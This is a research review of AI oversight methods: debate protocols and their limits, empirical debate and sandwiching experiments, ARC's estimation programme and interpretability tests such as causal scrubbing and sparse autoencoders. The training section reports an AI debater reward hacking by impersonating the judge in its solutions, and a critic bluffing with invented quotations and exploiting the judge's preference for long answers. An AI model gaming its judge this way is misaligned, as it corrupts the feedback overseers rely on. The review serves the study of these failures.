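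The theorem requires the AI system to be able to produce an argument that careful people could have checked in full. If a model reached its conclusion by a shortcut, the version that people can follow may be too long to write. A polynomial bound offers little reassurance, because n^100 is also polynomial. The theorem therefore shows what debate can do under this requirement, but it does not restore the hope that obfuscated arguments defeated.

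### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that again splits arguments into parts but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

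Suppose Alice splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 20 per cent chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she does the same with that subclaim in the next round, the error shrinks to 4 points, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

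Bob could abuse this rule by doubting every honest argument a little. The protocol prevents that only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. A proof with 50 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 50.

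If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ from an honest argument with d levels, whatever Bob does. If she often lies, some Bob can keep her average close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and debate the rest.

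Two details limit what the theorem implies about training. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and about 11 billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good Bob exists, but experiments would have to show that training can find him.

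An earlier version of the theorem defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later became co-authors, found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each subclaim. The corrected guarantee applies to a different set of arguments than the earlier version claimed.

### A limit on debate

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob can either choose one to examine further or show that her argument depends too delicately on them, in which case she loses.

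Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that is true only if a majority support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, she might be wrong about only one, and Bob would object to the argument itself.

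With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 debates would catch it with 95 per cent probability, while an exhaustive search of the tree would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims. Honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other player does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed only that honest answers would win on average, and its Bob had to adapt to a particular Alice.

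The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker who is right 90 per cent of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human judgements. For three levels of majorities as narrow as 50 out of 99, that is 100,000. This refutes a whole class of methods, as in the last step of Christiano's procedure, but here the class is precisely defined as every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box that one can question but not inspect. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up that assumption in some way.

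Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question the use of two debaters because debate assumes that they are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In their method, a single AI system proves its answer to a person who checks a sample of the judgements behind it. The method works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that such a method cannot work for every computation. Conclusions that depend on every step are therefore a problem with or without a second debater.

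Other results do not address obfuscation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of questions to the judge can grow very slowly with the size of the problem, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out a possible failure that these theorems do not cover, in which honest debaters follow all the rules but still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

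### When an assumption turns out to be false

Li and colleagues proved their limit using only their stated definitions. Many other results about what computers cannot do depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used of these assumptions turned out to be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c, the algorithm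 takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker version of the result. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which a Claude model discovered.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. One example is finding k people in a network of n who all know each other. If the hypothesis were true, no method could be much faster than trying every group of k. Fortnow notes that such conclusions are not false just because the hypothesis is. The problems may still be hard, but researchers need a new reason to think so.

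The refutation is also narrow. It gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem and does not settle whether P equals NP. Even for 3-SAT, the gain grows extremely slowly as the number of variables, n, increases. With logarithms to base 2 and hidden constants ignored, the new exponent is still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰, far more than in any real problem. Someone who cared only about problems of practical size would have lost little by believing the hypothesis.

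People often believe such assumptions because attempts to disprove them have failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft on why people believed several conjectures of this kind. One reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none, which the draft calls worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Barnes and Christiano's statement that they could see no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones has the same weakness, and far fewer people had looked for a way.

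If an assumption behind a refutation fails, the damage depends on how much of the refutation relied on it. In another example of obfuscation, a debater claims that a huge number is prime because none of many ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, but cannot say which range contains a factor without factoring the number. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example but not the one with A, B and C. Before dropping a research programme because of an argument on paper, researchers should check whether the argument has a second example that does not need the same assumption.

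### The Alignment Research Center's programme

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on problems of this kind. Its current programme also assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. If someone could scramble a neural network this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms. If the cryptographers are wrong, this precaution may be unnecessary.

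An ARC staff member, speaking only for himself, says ARC hopes to use these records to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. Ordinary testing can miss a failure that happens once in a billion uses, so ARC wants to infer its frequency from how the model works, without having to see it happen.

The staff member illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating an average score for the whole numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 that score +1 and 470 that score −1, the total is +60. Ordinary sampling extrapolates from these numbers to the rest and gives an estimate of 60/1,000 = 0.06. An estimator of the kind ARC wants starts from a reason to expect an average of zero, and it uses the 1,000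 scores only for the numbers that were checked, leaving the expected average for the rest at zero. Its estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006, which is much closer to the truth.

ARC's **Matching Sampling Principle** generalises this idea. Under the principle, every type of network and desired precision has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC has an estimator that beats sampling for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron, and is looking for estimators for other types. A proof that even one type has no estimator meeting the principle's conditions would refute it.

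Trained networks are harder to estimate than random ones because training gives them structure. ARC expects that whenever an estimator fails on a network, there is an explanation that would correct the estimate if added. Like the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, this is a claim that something exists, so a failed search for an explanation does not refute it.

The programme is still far from a method that a developer could use. ARC has only begun to think about how to handle real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. It has spent very little time recently on what behaviour to reward, which the staff member considers its most neglected problem. ARC has mostly paused its work on detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, and nobody has turned that idea into a precise conjecture. ARC also does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of structure. The staff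 member says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag", but he does not say how long the failure would have to continue.

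## Testing debate and other oversight methods against known answers

Developers want scalable oversight for work that nobody can check, but on such work nobody can tell whether the judge has found the right answer. Researchers therefore test the methods on questions with known answers. They hide the answers, or the text that contains them, from the judge, run the oversight method, and then score the judge's decisions.

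Researchers have long tested debate on questions with known answers. In 2022, two studies found that debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, but by early 2024, two more had found large benefits with questions from the same collection.

### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model on tasks where experts hold the correct answers. The name reflects the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and others put it into practice in 2022. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring a method's effect by comparing results under non-expert supervision with results under expert supervision. In the paper's own sandwiching experiment, which does not use debate, a user who knows little about software works with a model on a requirements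 document for a program, and an expert evaluator judges how closely the document matches what the user wanted.

Julian Michael, who ran some of the debate experiments, explained the reasoning behind sandwiching in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a method lets non-experts perform at expert level, it may also let experts supervise work beyond their own level.

Most debate studies save money by replacing the experts with an answer key. Researchers can then calculate how much of the gap a method closes:

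share of gap closed = (accuracy with the method − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

If judges answer 50 per cent of questions correctly unaided and 70 per cent with an oversight method such as debate, and experts answer 90 per cent correctly, the method closes half the gap between judges and experts. An answer key shows whether a judge chose the right option, but not whether the judge had a good reason.

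### Choosing the gap, the baseline and the judges

The easiest way to create a gap between the debaters and the judge is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a short story, and the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The story is obscure fiction, so the judge can't already know the answer. This judge lacks only information, whereas people who supervise a very capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow its reasoning. To imitate that situation, researchers can show everyone the whole problem and pair a weak judge with stronger debaters. This creates a gap in skill, but it may be too small to test anything.

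The baseline matters just as much. The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, **consultancy**, in which one adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

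Consultancy can be very easy to beat. Suppose that a judge agrees with a correct consultant with probability a and with an incorrect one with probability b. The judge's accuracy is then

(a + 1 − b) / 2

If consultants argue for the right answer half the time, a judge who believes them 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, scores 50 per cent, the same as chance. Michael said in his talk that an AI judge in one well-known study believed the consultant about that often.

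In **open consultancy**, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that the adviser chose correctly on 84 per cent of text questions with no hidden source. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would also score 84 per cent, which is hard for debate to beat. But that judge would accept all of the adviser's mistakes, which oversight is meant to catch. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if a second debater opposed it, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

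Researchers must also decide how much to train the judges. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes. Other studies have used online workers with no practice. Training, like other kinds of help, makes a failure stronger evidence against the method, but a success with trained judges may not carry over to the people a developer could hire.

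### Debates about short stories

The two null results and the two successes all came from experiments on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts in these studies were science-fiction stories, and the researchers reduced each question to one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for opposing answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw it alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting.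 Accuracy on these questions was 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with quotations, and 71.7 per cent with quotations and arguments. The quotations seemed to help, but adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not responded to each other, so a second study added counter-arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, and let them abstain. The judges answered 74.8 per cent of questions correctly with the story and quotations, 72.8 per cent when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2 per cent after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically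 significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because two readers who checked a sample rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, losing a few points for each one. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). On average, they had seen only 3.5 per cent of the story. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team devised consultancy after months of collecting debates.

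Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 per cent when it argued for the right answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Human judges, whom the team had selected and trained over several weeks, were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent unaided. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively.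 An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap between that score and the unaided AI judges' score.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations without arguments | 74.8 | 72.2 |
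| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Consultancy | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Consultancy | 78 | 88 |

### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences from the earlier studies: longer debates, a judge who could ask questions, and the hidden story. Later experiments give little support to the first two. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were just as accurate when they could not ask questions, and that AI judges did no better after three rounds than after one or two. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. Both tests of length used AI judges, so length may still matter more to human judges.

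The debaters' skill explains part of the pattern. Judges did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 was arguing, but they did do better with debate when the debate team or the improved GPT-4-Turbo argued. But the writers in the 2022 studies were paid professionals who earned bonuses for persuading judges, so a lack of skill is probably not why those studies failed.

Hiding the story from the judges probably made the most difference. In the two-turn study, judges who had the story and quotations were already right on 81 per cent of the questions they chose to answer, which left little room for the arguments to help. Khan and colleagues' judges, who couldn't see the story, were right 60 per cent of the time without help.

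The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help people who already have the quotations, while the later ones tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one adviser or none. Debate seems to have done well on the second test but failed the first. In an additional experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were much more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw the arguments, because free prose gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Much of the benefit of these debates may therefore come from having two opponents choose the evidence.

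The null results refuted the narrow claim that short written arguments noticeably improve the accuracy of people who have a few minutes with the text and both sides' quotations. The one-turn paper described itself as "not strong evidence" against debate more generally, but the two-turn paper concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading questions. A counterexample appeared within about a year. A funder who had dropped debate because of the two titles would have treated two failed existence-proof experiments as a refutation of debate in general.

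None of these four studies separately varied human judges' access to the story and whether they saw arguments. A team could do so with four groups, hiding the story or making it available for five minutes, and providing quotations with or without arguments. About 250 judgements per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent. The total of 1,000 is close to the 953 that Khan and colleagues collected in their final test. If arguments helped only when the story was hidden, the 2022 results would reflect the judges' access to the text. If arguments never helped, developers could drop them and have debaters compete using only quotations.

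### From hidden text to gaps in skill

An oversight method that helps a judge who has not seen the story may not help a judge who can see the whole problem but lacks the skill to solve it. Almost any true quotation tells the first judge something new, but the second needs a different kind of help, such as someone pointing out the line where a calculation goes wrong.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with AI judges on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. When there was a hidden article, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Reading the article was better still for all of them. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate beat consultancy, but its results against direct answering were mixed:

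| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most relevant, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow the debates and Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. These two rows suggest a small benefit at best. A year later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the core difficulty for such studies as simulating the future gap between people and superhuman AI.

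*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason for the mixed results. It compared debate with consultancy on programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was true in three of the five pairings of models. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

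This suggests a quick test of one necessary condition, that the critic is more accurate than the judge. Before running any debates, a team can have the critic and the judge separately mark a few hundred answers. If the critic does no better, it can't help the judge much, and a failed debate would be no evidence about debate between more capable models. The team should find a better critic first.

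Even with capable advisers, debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, the collaborative procedure raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 per cent but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

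### Human judges with nothing hidden

Debate has improved the accuracy of human judges in some recent experiments. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it (from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent). AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did better than the human judges, reaching 78.5 per cent after debate.

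*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

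The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, and even people who guessed the second time would have improved on average. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6 per cent is also compatible with guessing, as the 95 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 68 per cent. The final scores of the two groups differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

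Among other participants, who read debates and later discussed them in groups, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent before the discussion. Combined with the first group, their accuracy after debate was 61.3 per cent, which is much harder to explain by luck. Debate probably helped these judges, but much less than it helped Khan and colleagues' trained judges, who could not see the stories.

The judges' confidence was also a less useful guide to their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study than in Khan and colleagues'. In the Khan study, about two-thirds of judgements were made with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those were correct. At the same threshold, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74 per cent of the time.

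AI judges gave no consistent result in the same study. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheap and fast, but an experiment with AI judges can't settle whether debate would help people, and an experiment with people can't settle whether it would help AI judges.

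### Training the debaters

In most of these studies, the debaters were models following instructions. The original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning debates, in the hope that they would learn to be truthful. As Michael pointed out in his talk, making the judge more accurate is only a step towards that goal.

In an early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. Judges became more accurate as the model got better at winning. The study also compared one-turn debates with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments from two separately trained consultants. These two formats look identical to the judge, but judges were more accurate with the debate-trained models. Training to beat an opponent had apparently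 taught those models to write more useful arguments.

Results from training without hidden text were less clear until recently. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of several arguments, and found that adding a critic helped but optimising it added little.

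In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, read it and wrote a critique of limited length. A weaker model, which did not change during training, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of eight votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for scoring, so the test followed the logic of sandwiching.

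For comparison, they trained Alice with the judge but without Bob. She soon learned to exploit the judge, which is called **reward hacking**. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob present, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed 45 per cent of the gap between the other two results, though the gain was only two points. It was more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

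A second experiment made the judge worse by stopping it from reasoning at length. Bob then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the better judge and no reply. Extra rounds had made no difference in most earlier studies, but the debaters in those studies had not been trained to use them.

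This is the best existence proof so far that debate can improve training when the judge can see the whole problem. It covers one subject, where every problem has a definite answer, and the judge and debaters were similar models. It gives little indication of how debate would work on a policy proposal or a research plan, where a persuasive wrong argument may be harder to expose.

### What would count against debate

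Debate depends on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, judges should become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, as both debaters get better at winning. A clear fall in accuracy would be evidence against debate itself, if the honest debater knew the flaw in the other side's case and the judge could understand it. Low accuracy in one experiment is much weaker evidence, because the debaters may have been unskilled or the judges unprepared.

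One version of debate has already failed a test of this kind. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques in 2026, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. They think models will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem in their experiments, but such limits also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The fix was reasonable, but if researchers can answer every failure with another rule, no experiment will refute the claim that some form of debate works.

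In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues came close to setting a public standard for success. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over the judge answering alone, and ideally a result as good as letting the judge read the hidden article. They found neither, but remained optimistic, partly because they had not trained the debaters and partly because the judges' training had probably prepared them better for direct questions than for debates. They also called for studies with human judges.

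These replies led to new tests, and by late 2026 the first results for trained debaters and for human judges were modestly favourable. By Lakatos's standard, debate is still a progressive research programme. But the 2024 standard appeared together with the results, and it described only what success would look like. It is much harder to find researchers who have said in print what result would make them give up on debate.

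To make such a commitment, a team could pick programming problems that judges can read in full, train non-expert judges for ten hours, and fix the rules of debate after a pilot study. The judges would then assess 1,000 answers before the debaters are trained and 1,000 comparable answers afterwards. The team would count a fall in the judges' accuracy of five percentage points or more as a failure. If accuracy is around 70 per cent and the judgements are independent, the margin of error on the change is about four points, so chance would rarely produce such a fall.

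Two checks would make a failure hard to dismiss. The critic should mark at least 85 per cent of the answers correctly when asked privately. Experts who read the debates should also find that the honest side identified the real mistake in at least 80 per cent of the cases where there was one. If the critic passes the first check but not the second, the cause may be an obfuscated argument or poor training. The team should investigate that before blaming the judges. If the debates pass both checks and accuracy still falls, judges are rejecting good refutations. A developer should then not use that protocol to train models, even if a different form of debate might work.

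## Testing interpretability claims and interpretability tools

Researchers can check a judge's decisions in a debate experiment against known answers, but nobody has such answers for the inside of a language model. They therefore need indirect tests of whether an explanation of how a network produces an output is true. Whether the tool behind the explanation helps with a task, such as spotting harmful requests, is a separate question. An investigator may still find a bug with a tool that gives only rough explanations, and a correct account of how a model chooses pronouns may be no use to a safety team.

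### A circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, performs indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gets about 80 per cent of such prompts right.

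The explanation uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. It groups the 26 heads into seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, the "S-inhibition heads" use this to reduce attention to "John", and the "name-mover heads" copy the remaining name.

The evidence came from intervening on the model as it ran. In **activation patching**, for instance, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activity from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues then judged the whole explanation by three criteria: whether the chosen heads do the task about as well as the full model, whether the explanation leaves out heads that matter, and whether it includes any that don't. They reported that the results supported the explanation but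 also showed gaps in it.

This was an existence proof that people can trace a behaviour learned in ordinary training through the parts of a language model, with experimental support for each part. It covered one small model and one sentence pattern. It did not show that anyone could do the same for deception in a large model, or that such an explanation would help a developer. We would have learned little from a failed attempt, because the team could have missed a circuit that was there.

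### Scrambling what should not matter

Redwood Research developed **causal scrubbing**, a method that tests a whole explanation of a network at once. Such an explanation implies that some details of the input make no difference to some components. Researchers can scramble those details and check whether the model still performs.

Suppose that one part of the explanation is that a certain S-inhibition head responds only to the position of the repeated name. Which name it is and what the sentence is about should not matter. The test then has four steps:

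1. For every component in the explanation, list what it is supposed to depend on.
2. Pick another prompt at random that matches on those points. "When Tom and Alice walked to the park, Tom handed a ball to" would do for this head, because the repeated name again comes first.
3. Replace the head's activity on the original prompt with its activity on the new one. Do the same for the other components, working backwards from the output. Components outside the explanation can take their activity from any prompt.
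4. Measure how well the model still does the task.

The usual score compares this with the intact model and with a model whose activity all comes from random prompts:

share of performance preserved = (scrubbed − random) / (intact − random)

If the right name outscores the wrong one by an average of 3 points in the intact model, 0 in the randomised model and 2.1 in the scrubbed model, the explanation preserves 70 per cent of the performance.

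A low score means that something in the explanation is false or missing. A high score is harder to interpret. An explanation in which every detail matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. Two mistakes can also cancel out and leave the score high. No pass mark is natural either, since 70 per cent could mean that the explanation is right for most prompts or half right for all of them. To run a falsification experiment, researchers have to choose the pass mark beforehand and state which details are irrelevant under the explanation.

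### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often copy only the part of a component's activity that lies along one direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of units. They hope the direction carries a single piece of information. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer even when the direction plays no part in how the network normally works.

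A network with three units is enough to show how. For an input x,

a = x, b = 0, c = x, and output = 2b + c

The output always equals x, and information about x reaches the output only through c. Unit a follows the input but has no effect on the output, and unit b could affect the output but never changes.

A researcher runs this network on the inputs 1 and 5, then patches the first run along the direction that weights a and b equally. The average of a and b is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to both a and b. The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if a and b carried the input to the output.

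The fix is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here a, and patch again. Unit b is 0 in both runs, so the second patch changes nothing and the output stays at 1. Patching c alone changes the output to 5.

Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions of this kind in GPT-2 small, including on the John and Mary task, and also showed what a genuine direction looks like. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion would also rule out some sensible explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply does not undermine the three-unit example, which refutes the claim that a successful patch always locates the information but does not show how often patches mislead in real models.

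### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

Five researchers did a good deal of manual work to find the 2022 circuit, which covers one kind of sentence. Many people hoped for a tool that would find a network's meaningful parts automatically. Individual neurons looked unsuitable as those parts because many respond to unrelated things. This may happen because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

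A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, few of them active at once:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activity at one layer, each d is a direction that represents a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides while keeping the number of active features small. For a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, x might contain 2,304 numbers and m, the number of features, might be 73,728, with about 160 active at a time.

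In May 2024, Anthropic reported features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The result was an existence proof that SAEs could produce recognisable concepts at that scale. *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* criticised the results as "cherry-picked proofs of concept" that did not yet show SAEs were competitive for finding and fixing problems.

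Researchers mostly judged SAEs by two scores. Explained variance measures how closely the features reproduce the original activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The interpretability score measures how well a description of a feature predicts which passages activate it. A language model describes what some of the passages that activate the feature have in common, and a second model call uses that description to predict which other passages activate the feature.

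### Running the method on a random network

A high score is evidence of a discovery only if the score would be lower when there is nothing to discover. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, some popular methods produced much the same map as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

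Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the original and randomised versions overlapped.

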